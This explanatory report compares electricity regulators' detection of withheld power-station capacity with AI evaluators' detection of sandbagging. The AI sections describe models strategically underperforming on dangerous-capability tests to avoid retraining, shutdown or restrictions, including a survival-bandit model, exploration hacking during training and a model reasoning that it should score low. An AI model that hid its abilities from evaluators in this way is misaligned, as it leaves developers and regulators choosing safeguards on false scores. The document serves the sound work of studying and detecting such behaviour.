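# What detecting withheld power-station capacity can teach about detecting AI sandbagging

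## How power stations and AI systems can hide what they can do

Capacity withholding means keeping working power-station capacity off the electricity market, usually to raise the price. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on a test, here a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Electricity regulators have spent more than two decades learning to detect withholding, while research on detecting sandbagging is only a few years old. In both cases, an investigator starts with a power station or AI model that has delivered less than expected. The cause may be a fault, a lack of ability or a decision to hold back, and the investigator cannot tell which from the size of the shortfall.

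No published work appears to compare withheld power-station capacity with AI sandbagging. The facts about each field come from that field's literature, but the parallels between them are this report's own argument, and neither electricity regulators nor AI researchers have endorsed them.

### How a wholesale electricity auction sets the price

In a wholesale electricity market, power stations sell to utilities and traders, who sell on to homes and businesses. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale prices in the United States. According to FERC's *2024 Energy Primer*, two-thirds of the country's demand lies in regions where a system operator runs the grid. The operator is independent of the sellers and uses their competing offers to decide which stations generate.

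The operator ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until supply equals demand. If competition works, each owner offers at about the station's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of electricity, which for a gas or coal station is largely fuel. The most expensive offer that the operator accepts sets the price, and every station that runs receives that same price. (Real auctions are messier. Where power lines are congested, for instance, prices differ from place to place.)

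The table describes an invented market and gives capacity in megawatts (MW). A 100 MW station running at full capacity for an hour produces 100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

| Station | Capacity (MW) | Marginal cost ($ per MWh) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Nuclear | 300 | 10 | 500 |
| Coal | 200 | 30 | 700 |
| Efficient gas | 200 | 40 | 900 |
| Old gas | 100 | 60 | 1,000 |
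| Oil | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |

On a mild evening, with demand at 650 MW, the coal station is the most expensive one the operator needs, so the price is $30. The nuclear station also receives $30, three times its marginal cost. ACER, the European Union's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators, considers this margin legitimate because owners can use it to cover their fixed costs. A price above a station's marginal cost is therefore not a sign of abuse.

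Suppose 100 MW of the nuclear station's capacity disappears. On the mild evening, the operator turns to the efficient gas station and the price rises from $30 to $40. On a hot afternoon, with demand at 950 MW, the same loss means the operator also needs the oil station, and the price rises from $60 to $200. The supply curve is nearly flat in its middle and steep at its end, so losing a megawatt raises the price far more when supply is tight. The owner gains overall only if it has enough other electricity left to sell at the higher price.

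Buyers do little to limit the jump in price. FERC describes demand as insensitive to price in the short term, because people find it hard to do without electricity and most households pay a preset rate, so they never see the hourly price. The grid can store only a portion of what customers need, so the operator can't draw on a large stockpile and production has to match consumption at every moment.

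The price would jump in the same way if a pump had failed at the nuclear station, so a high price can show a regulator when withholding would matter but is weak evidence that it happened. If 200 MW went missing on the hot afternoon, the market would run short, and ACER explains that the price would then properly reflect the estimated value to consumers of the electricity they would lose, which can be very high. ACER therefore distinguishes abnormal prices from artificial ones. An abnormal price is extreme by the market's usual standards, though a real shortage may fully justify it. An artificial price may look ordinary, but it differs from the price that fair competition would have produced.

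### Physical and economic withholding

*Competition in Wholesale Electric Power Markets*, by Fox-Penner, Taylor and colleagues, reproduces FERC's November 2001 definition of withholding. A supplier withholds physically if it "fails to offer its output to the market" when the market price is higher than the full extra cost of producing it. A supplier withholds economically if it asks a price "above both its full incremental costs and the market price", so that nobody buys the output. In the invented market, the nuclear station's owner could withhold 100 MW physically by falsely reporting a breakdown, or economically by offering it at $500. Either way, the oil station runs and everyone pays $200.

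The 2001 wording was a proposal. Commenters told FERC that it was vague or too restrictive, and the commission proposed revisions in 2003. Fox-Penner and his co-authors, consultants at The Brattle Group, thought the standard would prohibit much harmless behaviour along with the harmful, and they wanted FERC to presume that a markup of around ten per cent over marginal cost was lawful. The definitions are still a clear statement of the idea, but sellers also have to follow more detailed rules. As FERC's *Conditions for Public Utility Market-Based Rate Authorization Holders* (2006) explains, a seller that joins an operator's market agrees to follow that operator's FERC-approved rulebook.

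The European definition is close to the American one. It appears in ACER's (2024) updated guidance on the EU regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets, published on 18 December. The guidance does not bind national regulators. ACER describes withholding as keeping available capacity from being offered competitively when a competitive offer would have made a profit at prevailing prices. An owner withholds physically by not offering the capacity at any price, and economically by offering it at or above the market price, at a level that does not reflect marginal cost, so that it goes unused. ACER counts opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, as part of marginal cost. This matters for hydropower because a reservoir holds only so much water, and an owner who saves it for an hour when electricity will be worth more is using it sensibly.

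ACER does not treat withholding as automatically unlawful. It advises regulators to establish first that the owner could influence the price, as an owner can when the market cannot meet peak demand without its stations. They must then ask whether the owner had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason for withholding. Neither step requires proof of intent, although ACER adds that with intent, any action involving withholding can amount to attempted manipulation. Regulators can thus reach a finding largely by ruling out legitimate reasons, once they have shown that the station worked, that running it would have been profitable, and that the owner could influence the price.

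It is hard to tell when an owner's reason for withdrawing capacity is false. Owners report a full loss of a station's ability to generate as an outage and a partial loss as a derate. Most of these reports describe ordinary mechanical trouble or maintenance, but the American Antitrust Institute (2014), a research and advocacy group, warned that owners can also withdraw capacity under the pretence of retirement or unplanned maintenance.

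A station may be offline because it is broken, because its owner is pretending it is broken, or because it works but would lose money by running. FERC's *Order Rejecting Filing* (2020) recounts a dispute in the central United States that was partly about the third case. The market monitor, a watchdog over the market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, argued that declaring a station unavailable amounts to offering it at an infinite price. It also accepted that an owner is not withholding if it reasonably expects the cost of making the station available to exceed the net revenue. The monitor's list of suspicious cases included two stations that were on long-term "economic" outages but physically able to operate. It said they had contributed to more than $33 million in congestion costs on a single constraint since December 2017. Power producers answered that such stations may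 run for only a few days a year, and that keeping them staffed and ready costs money. FERC rejected the rule change that the operator and its monitor wanted. The dispute shows that, to establish withholding, a regulator needs to know whether running a station would have been profitable as well as whether the station could run.

An owner's other dealings sometimes reveal that it is hiding capacity. ACER describes a hypothetical case in which the owner of a 300 MW station tells the grid operator that it will not generate through the morning peak. The owner has also sold much of the station's output for those hours. The grid operator expects a shortage and pays the owner to run, and the owner then reverses its notice. The sales contradict the notice because the owner could not have honoured them with the station off.

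### Sandbagging and what depends on the score

AI developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as hacking. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". A model underperforms when it scores well below the best it could achieve with good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or training that bring out its ability. The underperformance is strategic when the developer or the model holds back because a low score brings some benefit, so accidental low scores don't count.

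A low score can be useful because decisions about release and safeguards depend on it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and partners, notes that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use dangerous-capability evaluations to trigger safety plans. If a model hides a dangerous ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards, and neither users nor outside bodies will understand the risk. According to *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), rules such as the EU's AI Act also increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger scrutiny, so a model that suppressed its abilities could escape mandatory evaluations or restrictions on deployment.

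Withheld power-station capacity harms buyers only until the station comes back, whereas a hidden AI ability does its damage when it reappears after release, in a setting whose safeguards were designed for a system without it.

Taylor and colleagues use "sandbagging" more loosely, for any case of a model concealing its true capabilities, and they describe ways this could happen by mistake. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow training method that only hides it. Or a developer might train a model to stop refusing requests but penalise only open refusals, and so teach it to do poor work without saying so. Van der Weij and colleagues' narrower definition treats these cases as accidents, which matters more to someone deciding whom to blame. Evaluators should still worry about them, because the score misses an ability the model has.

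### When the developer is the strategist, and when the model is

A company under pressure to release a new model might know which test a regulator will use, train the model to fail that test, pass the review and put the model on sale. This is developer sandbagging, and it closely resembles an owner hiding a station's capacity. In both cases, a firm with a motive misleads an outside body about a machine that has none. Investigators could also look for similar evidence. To prove manipulative intent in energy markets, ACER suggests evidence such as communications, trading plans and instructions for designing trading algorithms. An AI company that had trained a model to fail would probably have left comparable records in staff messages and the training data.

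In model sandbagging, the model underperforms in pursuit of some goal of its own, such as avoiding retraining or restrictions. The equivalent would be a power station that withheld capacity without anyone at the company intending it. Such a model is strategic in the sense that its behaviour varies with its situation, which does not require it to be conscious. Because the developer need not have intended the underperformance and is itself deceived, there may be no incriminating email to find. However, the developer has the fullest access to the model and a reason to help investigators, which a power company under suspicion seldom has.

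Motive is also harder to establish for an AI model than for a power-station owner. A regulator can estimate what an owner stood to gain from market prices, station costs and a list of what the owner sells. A model's incentive depends on what it believes. *Propensities Please* (2026) states that a model has reason to sandbag only if it believes that it is being evaluated and that a high score might have bad consequences. The researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions, each with a note presenting the task as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. They then trained the model on synthetic documents meant to teach it that evaluators would penalise high performance. Sandbagging rose from 43% of questions to 96%, which supports the idea that beliefs about consequences drive the behaviour. An evaluator looking for a motive therefore has to find out what a model has absorbed about its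 own testing, and there is no equivalent of a published market price to consult.

### "Will not" or "cannot"

Economic withholding leaves an offer on file, which a regulator can compare with the station's costs. A false outage leaves only a claim about the condition of a machine. Sandbagging is more like a false outage, because a failed test amounts to a claim that the ability is absent, and the evaluator has to decide whether to believe it. Every detection method, in either field, should be judged by whether it can distinguish a machine that cannot deliver from one that will not, or whose owner will not let it.

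For one special case, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method from forensic neuropsychology, where examiners need to recognise people who feign memory loss or other impairments. The examiner sets multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers will guess and score at about the level of chance, so a score well below chance is evidence that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and a guesser would get 10 or fewer only about once in seven thousand attempts.

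However, the method catches only models that fake ignorance clumsily. A model that aimed for 25 correct answers would pass as ignorant, and van der Weij and colleagues showed that researchers can get models to hit chosen target scores. Even a clumsy attempt may not push the score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions instead of steering away from the correct answers. So although a score below chance can prove that a model is withholding correct answers, a score at chance does not prove that it doesn't know them.

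More often, evaluators try to bring out the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues distinguish elicitation from detection. Elicitation means recovering a model's full performance, whatever the reason it underperformed. Detection means establishing whether the model was sandbagging, while avoiding both false alarms and misses. Extra training may raise an honest model's score as well as a sandbagging model's, so a higher score afterwards does not show that the model was sandbagging.

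Electricity regulators face the same two errors. Fox-Penner and colleagues observe that any imperfect enforcement process will let some violators go or punish some innocent people. Punishing an owner for a genuine repair is unfair, and it may lead other owners to run stations that need maintenance. For an AI evaluator, a miss may put a dangerous model into use with weak safeguards, while a false alarm may hold back a harmless one. How much certainty about motive is needed depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to fine a power company has to show that the shortfall was deliberate, but an evaluator choosing safeguards can act once the model shows the ability, even without knowing why its first score was low.

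## When holding back pays

An owner that withholds capacity loses the profit on that capacity but earns more on what it still sells. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) points out in its appendix *Market power in generation* that an owner may be able to raise the price but have no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained.

Suppose the owner of the nuclear station in the invented market has no other stations. On the mild evening, withholding 100 of its 300 MW raises the price from $30 to $40. The owner earns an extra $2,000 an hour on the 200 MW it still runs, but loses $2,000 an hour on the withheld 100 MW, each of which would have earned $20 above marginal cost. It therefore gains nothing, although the price has risen by a third for everyone. On the hot afternoon, the same withholding raises the price from $60 to $200. The owner then gains $28,000 an hour on the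 capacity it still runs and loses $5,000 on the rest, for a net gain of $23,000 an hour.

### The profit from withholding one megawatt

Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, turn this trade-off into a formula and apply it to 40 coal and gas units in Germany. They start from a company's profit in a single hour:

profit = output × (market price − marginal cost) + forward sales × (forward price − market price)

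The second part of the formula accounts for forward contracts, which are agreements to sell power later at a price fixed now. The company receives the forward price on that power whatever the market price turns out to be, so the formula replaces the market price with the forward price.

If the company withholds one megawatt, it loses the margin on it, meaning the market price minus the marginal cost. In return, the market price rises by the slope of the supply curve, which is the number of euros the price moves when one megawatt leaves the market. The company collects that rise only on output it has not already sold forward. This gives:

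net profit = slope × (output − forward sales) − (market price − marginal cost)

Xu and colleagues call the difference between output and forward sales the company's net exposure. Their worked cases show how much each term matters.

| Slope (€/MWh per MW) | Net exposure (MW) | Margin (€/MWh) | Net profit per MW withheld (€ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 800 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.008 | 800 | 100 | −94 |
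| 0.04 | 800 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.04 | 4,900 | 1 | 195 |

In the first row, the price rise earns the company 0.008 × 800 = €6.40, and the company gives up €1 in margin. If the margin were €100, the same price rise would leave it about €94 worse off, so a company that wants a higher price does best to withhold a station that barely covers its costs. The last row combines a slope from the steepest 1% of hours with the exposure of a very large German generator, and Xu and colleagues estimate that such conditions occur in about one case in 100,000.

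From 2019 to 2024, withholding a megawatt would have been profitable in 18% of the hours they examined, counting each unit's hours separately. In the median case, it would have lost the company €13. Because the incentive varies from hour to hour, they could use a regression to test whether companies respond to it.

The weak point in these figures is the forward sales, which companies do not publish hour by hour. Xu and colleagues assumed that each company had sold forward its average output for the month, with separate averages for peak and off-peak hours. That is plausible at least for RWE, Germany's largest generator, which told investors in 2020 that it had already hedged more than 90% of its coal and gas output through 2023.

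### How forward contracts change the motive

Suppose the nuclear station's owner had sold 200 MW forward before the hot afternoon. After withholding 100 MW, it would have nothing left to sell at $200, so it would lose $5,000 an hour. If it had sold all 300 MW forward, it would have to buy 100 MW at $200 to honour its contracts, and withholding would cost it $19,000 an hour.

A company that has sold more than it is producing wants the price to fall, because it has to buy the difference. With a net exposure of −800 MW and a slope of 0.008, it would gain about €5 net from each extra megawatt it ran at a €1 loss. Xu and colleagues call this pushing in capacity, and estimate that it would have been profitable in 4% of the hours. They also cite economist Frank Wolak's 2000 work showing that a generator with enough forward contracts should try to drive the market price below its own marginal cost.

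Standard contracts cover a fixed quantity for a month or a year, while output changes every hour, which leaves companies exposed to either rising or falling prices. Xu and colleagues recommend forward contracts for individual hours, so that companies can match their sales to their output. They concede that a company would have to weigh this protection against the profit it could no longer make by raising prices.

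A little direct evidence suggests that forward contracts discourage withholding. In a study of California's high prices in 2000, the economists Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn found no significant sign of withholding by one supplier, which had apparently sold most of its output in advance. This is only one company, and Xu and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

However, a forward contract removes the motive only for power the company has already sold. The CMA found that British generators sell almost all their output forward, and reasoned that they could profit from withholding only by raising the price of future contracts. Buyers would pay more only if they expected the withholding to continue. But once a generator had sold at the higher price, it would be tempted to run its stations, so it would need a reputation for withholding even when that lost money. Scottish Power, one of the energy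 companies whose market power the CMA was assessing, argued that the CMA's model might overstate the gain from withholding by a factor of ten. It had an interest in saying so, but the CMA also thought the strategy risky.

Capacity payments, which reward owners for having capacity available, can weaken the motive to withhold too. *Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (Guo, Kroer and colleagues, 2023) modelled New York's capacity market and found that it prevents significant physical withholding when demand is fairly high, but is less effective when power lines are congested.

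### Pivotal suppliers

The formula does not include market share, so a company with a modest share can profit from withholding if the supply curve is steep and it has enough unsold output. Its position is even stronger in hours when the market cannot meet demand without its stations. Economists call such a supplier pivotal.

On the hot afternoon, the invented market has 1,100 MW of capacity and demand is 950 MW, so any owner of more than 150 MW is pivotal. If the four largest stations belonged to four companies, each would be pivotal at the same time. The efficient gas station has only 18% of the capacity, and on the mild evening the operator doesn't need it at all.

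For this reason Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), looks at how often a company's stations are indispensable and treats annual market shares as uninformative. It also asks whether the company can predict when its stations will be indispensable, since otherwise it cannot systematically exploit those hours. The authority found that RWE can predict them. RWE's stations were indispensable in fewer hours between May 2023 and April 2024 than in the previous period, but still often enough to exceed the threshold for presuming a dominant position. The authority did not find that RWE had withheld any capacity.

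Its next report found a strong rise in market power, according to a parliamentary question by Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues (2026), *Marktmacht am Strommarkt*. RWE and another generator, LEAG, were indispensable at certain times, and under some conditions these times could be forecast at least 24 hours ahead. That is early enough to inform bids in Germany's largest electricity market, an auction held the day before delivery.

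Withholding capacity is risky without a good forecast. The CMA lists what a generator would need to know, including demand, wind output and its rivals' costs. If the generator guesses wrong, it still loses the margin on the withheld capacity but may not get the higher price.

The ifo Institut's *Stromkonzerne nutzten ihre Marktmacht in Gaspreiskrise* (2026) estimates that market power brought Germany's largest generators between €10.7 billion and €20.5 billion in extra revenue from September 2021 to the end of 2022. The range is wide because it is hard to separate market power from the effect of expensive gas.

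### The same calculation for a sandbagging model

A similar account of sandbagging must specify what a model gains and loses by scoring low, and how it could know that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for this kind of modelling. It recommends applying what economists have learned about monitoring and about agents whose interests differ from their employer's, though it says AI evaluations will probably differ in some ways.

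Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, built a simple mathematical version. An agent faces a series of tasks that test for dangerous abilities, and each answer earns a danger score. The agent wants to behave dangerously, so the score is also its reward. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below, they release it and it can do as it likes for a set number of further steps. Rearranged, their condition for choosing a safer answer is:

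rise in the chance of release × (reward after release + reward so far) > reward given up during the test

In the simulations, the most dangerous option scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4, so holding back on one task lowers the agent's score by about 76. Over 100 free steps after release, the agent would score 7,840 on average. At the start of the test, a safe answer therefore makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of release by about one percentage point. The simulated agent soon settled on the safest option under a strict threshold, but under a lenient one it behaved dangerously for the first five to ten of the 50 tasks and then began mixing in safer answers.

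The agent in this model knows that it is being tested. An unsure agent would have to discount the gain from holding back by the probability of a test. If a safe answer raised the chance of release by ten percentage points, it would be worth 784 in a test and nothing outside one, so the agent would hold back only if it put the probability of a test above roughly one in ten. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, thus plays the same role as RWE's ability to predict when its stations will be indispensable. A model without it would have to hide its ability everywhere, even when it wanted to use it.

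Each megawatt a power station withholds pushes up the price of electricity, but a lower score helps a model only if it drops the model below a threshold it would otherwise have passed. A model that would have scored below the threshold anyway gains nothing by holding back, and one that would have scored far above it must lower its score a lot to benefit.

### Exploration hacking

Evaluators sometimes train a model before testing it, to bring out its full ability. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. This makes sandbagging harder because, as Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains, training will reinforce a good answer that the model happens to give while trying to do badly.

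The model can resist training by never producing the good answer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering what one tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail equally, the comparison gives no basis for reinforcing one over another, so training does not bring out the hidden ability.

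How easily a model can hold back depends on what it knows. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that has discovered an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system and wants to keep it secret. If evaluators reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine, it only has to avoid using that flaw, and it is very unlikely to use it by accident. A model that doesn't know which approach will succeed cannot reliably avoid it. Evaluators can also train the model on examples of good work by people or other AI systems, so that it no longer controls what it learns from. But such examples may not exist for abilities beyond those of any person or trusted system.

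Jang and colleagues list five requirements for exploration hacking. The model must recognise that it is in training, be inclined to reason strategically, work out an effective strategy, act on that strategy consistently, and keep doing so as training changes the model. For the leading models they examined, the main obstacle was acting on a strategy consistently. Given enough information about their training, the models could reason about holding back, but many did not do it.

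### A profit to calculate and a goal to guess

A regulator can estimate every term in the electricity formula. An evaluator of an AI model may know the threshold but not how much release is worth to the model, or whether it is worth anything.

Dyer and colleagues had to assume a motive for holding back, so they gave their agent a preference for dangerous behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a model can act on such a motive, but here too the researchers had supplied it.

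The motive is easier to measure in money when the developer is sandbagging. A developer that hid one dangerous ability would lose the revenue from that ability but could release the whole model sooner or with cheaper safeguards. An investigator could estimate the lost revenue and the gain from the company's accounts and plans.

### Removing the reward for a low score

A forward contract works by fixing the owner's price before the auction. The closest equivalent for AI would be to fix a model's permissions and safeguards before the test, so that the score could not change them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an agent that underperforms more when the result has more influence on its future deployment. In this model, the agent shows its full capability if the result has no influence.

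Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, reach a similar arrangement without assuming that the designer knows what the model wants. In their example, a designer evaluates a model and then decides which actions to permit. Testing works as well as full knowledge would if more capable models have goals closer to the designer's. If their goals are further away instead, testing is futile, and the designer does best to offer every model the same permissions.

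This solution sacrifices the main purpose of the test, which is to choose safeguards that suit a model's abilities. Permissions strict enough for the most dangerous model would needlessly restrict the harmless ones. The CMA's point about future contracts also applies here. If developers used one model's scores to set the next model's permissions, a model that cared about its successors would still have a reason to score low.

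A partial version may be more practical, just as an owner can sell part of its output forward. Developers could apply strong safeguards by default and let a low score relax them only slightly. They could also keep supervising a model after release, so that it gained less freedom by passing the test. Dyer and colleagues' simulations give this some support. With a strict threshold, a statistical test on the scores could hardly distinguish sandbagging from inability once the agent expected 100 steps of freedom, but it did reasonably well when the agent expected ten.

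Any such arrangement works only if the model believes the developer will keep to it. A contract binds a power company whatever its managers think, but a model acts on what it has learned about how people use its scores, as the model in *Propensities Please* did after training on documents about penalties. If a developer promised to ignore a score and then used it, later models might learn about the broken promise from their training data.

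Evaluators have one advantage over electricity regulators. Forward contracts discourage a power company from withholding capacity, but too many of them give it a reason to run stations at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one. If that is right, evaluators could reward high scores rather than just remove the reward for low ones, provided they could catch a model that cheated.

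## Duties to offer capacity and tests that prove it

Forward contracts weaken an owner's motive to withhold capacity. A regulator can also require the owner to offer its capacity, without changing that motive. In several American markets, owners accept this must-offer rule in return for a capacity payment. The rule helps investigators because an owner that has promised its capacity can no longer leave it off the market without giving a reason.

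### How a must-offer rule works

ISO New England (ISO-NE) runs the grid in six north-eastern US states. Its must-offer rule (ISO-NE, 2025) applies to any station with a capacity obligation, which is a promise to have a stated number of megawatts available over a set period. Whenever the station can physically run, its owner must offer at least that many megawatts in both the day-ahead market and the real-time market, which balances supply and demand on the day. If only part of the promised capacity is working, the owner must offer that part.

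An owner could obey this and still make the station useless, for instance by declaring that it needs a week's notice to start. ISO-NE therefore limits the total of a station's notice period, start-up time, minimum running time and minimum time off to 72 hours. If a station's design makes that impossible, the owner must offer its minimum output at a price of zero or schedule the station to run at that level. Offers must also reflect what the owner currently knows about the station's condition, and the owner must correct them if the condition changes during the day.

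Suppose the owner of the nuclear station in the invented market must offer all 300 MW but offers only 200 MW on the hot afternoon. Either 100 MW is physically unavailable, in which case the operator should have a report of it, or the owner has broken the rule. The operator can establish this without calculating that the owner stood to gain $23,000 an hour.

A station without a capacity obligation may make offers but doesn't have to, and a station that has promised only part of its capacity must offer only that part. The rule is also looser for wind and solar farms. If the operator can control a farm's output, the owner offers what it expects the farm to produce, and if not, the owner can skip the day-ahead market. These details date from July 2025 and may have changed since. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Tariff Revisions for ISO-NE Prompt Capacity Market* (2026), FERC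 has let ISO-NE replace capacity auctions held more than three years ahead with auctions held about one month ahead.

PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, also requires owners to offer their capacity earlier, in the auction where they sell promises to provide it. PJM's *Must Offer in Capacity Market requirement* (2025) extends this duty to all existing generation with capacity status, including wind, solar and batteries, from the 2026/27 delivery year. PJM's *Extending the Capacity Must-Offer Requirement to All Generation Capacity Resources* (2024) had argued that these newer resources were now numerous enough to belong in the auction's supply curve. PJM also amended its rules to clarify that exemption from the duty is no defense against a claim of market power.

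### Reporting outages and derates

An owner that must offer all its working capacity can withhold some only by misreporting what works or by asking a price that nobody will pay. ISO-NE's *Market Rule 1* (2025) makes owners responsible for reporting their stations' expected availability, including any trouble obtaining fuel and any physical limit that could reduce output that day.

A derate at the Berkshire gas-fired power station shows how such a report can fail. In January 2021, a pipeline company restricted the station's gas supply. The firm that handled the station's offers found replacement gas at a higher price, but the owner did not authorise the purchase. It asked ISO-NE to derate the station from 251 MW to 150 MW, below its obligation of 229 MW, and did not mention the gas it could have bought. Thompson Coburn's *Avoiding Enforcement Risk* (2026) recounts that FERC's enforcement staff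 found a breach because the owner based the reduction on economic factors, not on what the station could physically do. The owner seems to have been saving money on fuel, and the staff did not have to show that the owner wanted to raise the market price.

Comparing two sets of records can reveal an outage that an owner reported in only one of them. An industry database listed a hydroelectric station on a river, run by the Vermont utility Green Mountain Power, as unavailable on 823 days between September 2022 and December 2024. The utility reported outages to ISO-NE's control room for only 111 of those days. This was almost the reverse of withholding, since the utility was collecting capacity payments for a station that could not run. But the same comparison would expose an owner that told the control room about a fault and recorded none elsewhere.

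Charges can also depend on the type of outage recorded. During a severe winter storm, the owners of a station in PJM's market recorded an unplanned outage as maintenance, which spared them the charges for failing to perform when the grid needed the station.

Market monitors must refer suspected violations to FERC, whose enforcement staff can seek repayment of profits, a civil penalty and a period of compliance monitoring. Ruta Skucas, a lawyer who used to work at FERC, reports in *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities* (2026) that 16 of 22 referrals in the year to September 2025 led to further inquiries. Three of the year's settlements involved must-offer rules. The companies had offered nothing, offered too little, or asked prices so high that they did not expect to sell. The duty can therefore cover economic as well as physical withholding. In two of the three cases,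 FERC staff also found that the company had given the operator false or misleading information, which is a separate violation.

Grid operators in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania rely more on public disclosure. According to the Baltic TSOs' *Balancing Market Best Practice Guidance Document* (2024), a company with inside information about its own stations, such as an outage that would move prices, must publish it within an hour and may not trade on it first. The operators' software flags odd behaviour, and analysts discard alerts with an obvious cause, such as a drop in wind. If the analysts still cannot explain a case after checking other data, they may question the company. The operators advise companies to keep records that explain past decisions. Because ACER's guidance accepts economic reasons for withholding, the analysts may have to judge whether running the station would have been profitable,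 a question that ISO-NE's test of physical availability largely avoids.

### Stations without a capacity obligation

FERC has been reluctant to police physical withholding by stations that receive no capacity payment. In 2003, it refused to let the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) penalise such stations for withholding from the day-ahead market, because the penalties would amount to an unpaid duty to offer capacity. MISO asked to remove this exemption in December 2019, in the dispute over "economic" outages.

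MISO's market monitor argued that buying enough capacity for a whole region does not make every part of it competitive. The capacity zones follow state lines or utility territories, while congestion can make a single owner pivotal in a small area. Such an owner could avoid the penalties at little cost by staying out of the capacity auction, where prices had usually been close to zero. The monitor could act if the owner then asked an excessive price, but not if it declared the station unavailable. The monitor described a case from June 2016 in which an owner withheld one station and over-produced at others, contributing to congestion that cost more than $28 million. It had seen many possible cases but thought it pointless to investigate conduct for which there was no remedy.

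FERC rejected MISO's request in February 2020. It thought the proposed exception for owners that expected to lose money did not separate legitimate economic decisions clearly enough from attempts to use market power. The proposal did not make clear, for example, whether an owner would have to justify itself before every hour of the day-ahead market, or what would happen if it closed a station for a season that turned out to include a few profitable days. FERC expected owners to make offers just to avoid risking a later penalty, which would create an unpaid must-offer duty after all. The monitor was willing to discuss cases in advance, but MISO had not written this into the proposed rules. Commissioner Richard Glick agreed with the rejection but shared the monitor's concern about withholding, and urged MISO to keep looking for a solution.

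The stations at issue therefore remained exempt, although the monitor had described a plausible way to abuse the exemption. FERC objected mostly to the procedure, and several of its objections would have been met by a clearer list of acceptable reasons and a way to get a decision in advance.

### Capacity audits and unannounced test runs

An operator that pays for 300 MW wants proof that the station can produce it. ISO-NE schedules a first test within five business days of a new station entering service, without announcing the date or time. It orders the station to its upper operating limit. Once output has risen, the test lasts four hours at a nuclear or combined-cycle gas station and one hour at a simple gas turbine. The station's rating is its average metered output during the test, which ISO-NE adjusts for temperature at gas-fired stations so that cool weather does not raise their rating.

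When ISO-NE gives the order, it tells the station that this is an audit, so the surprise is limited. An owner that wants a new rating can request another test, knows it will come within five business days, and can cancel at any time before the order arrives.

Owners have even more control over the seasonal tests. They must test most stations' capacity every summer, normally at 80°F or above, and at least once every three years in winter, normally at or below freezing. An owner can run its station and tell ISO-NE up to five business days later which hours it wants to count. If the owner misses the seasonal deadline, the station's rating for that season falls to zero. For most stations, ISO-NE uses the lower of the seasonal rating and the rating from the unannounced test.

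ISO-NE can also order a capability audit at any time, and can check individual figures in an owner's offers, such as the start-up time. It can check a figure by issuing an unannounced order or by sampling the station's responses to past ordinary orders. If the evidence does not support the figure, ISO-NE restricts the owner to one that the evidence does support. To have the restriction lifted, the owner can submit a plan that explains the discrepancy, sets a timetable for fixing it and ends with a new test.

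These audits are better at catching exaggeration than concealment. A higher rating lets an owner sell more capacity, so owners are usually tempted to overstate it. ISO-NE's check of maximum output tests whether a station can reach the figure its owner has offered, so a station that could produce more would also pass. A good result in June also can't show whether a pump failed in August, so an owner could pass every test and then report a false outage on an afternoon when withholding is profitable. The earlier result would still help an investigator, who could ask the owner what had changed since the station last ran at full output.

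### What AI developers have promised

No one pays AI developers for capacity, but some have accepted duties about how hard they must try to bring out a model's abilities. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to test their most advanced models with state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during the test. The code gives sandbagging as an example of such deception.

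Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models that describes the evaluations and how the company elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would seldom reveal selective sandbagging. If a model held back on 2% of the tasks in a long test, five random samples would include one of those tasks only about one time in ten.

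The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, whether or not they sign the Code.

Developers have made similar commitments in their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it aimed to test models at their most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The framework listed sandbagging as a research area, separate from the dangerous abilities that trigger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for tests on models without the safety training that might obscure an ability.

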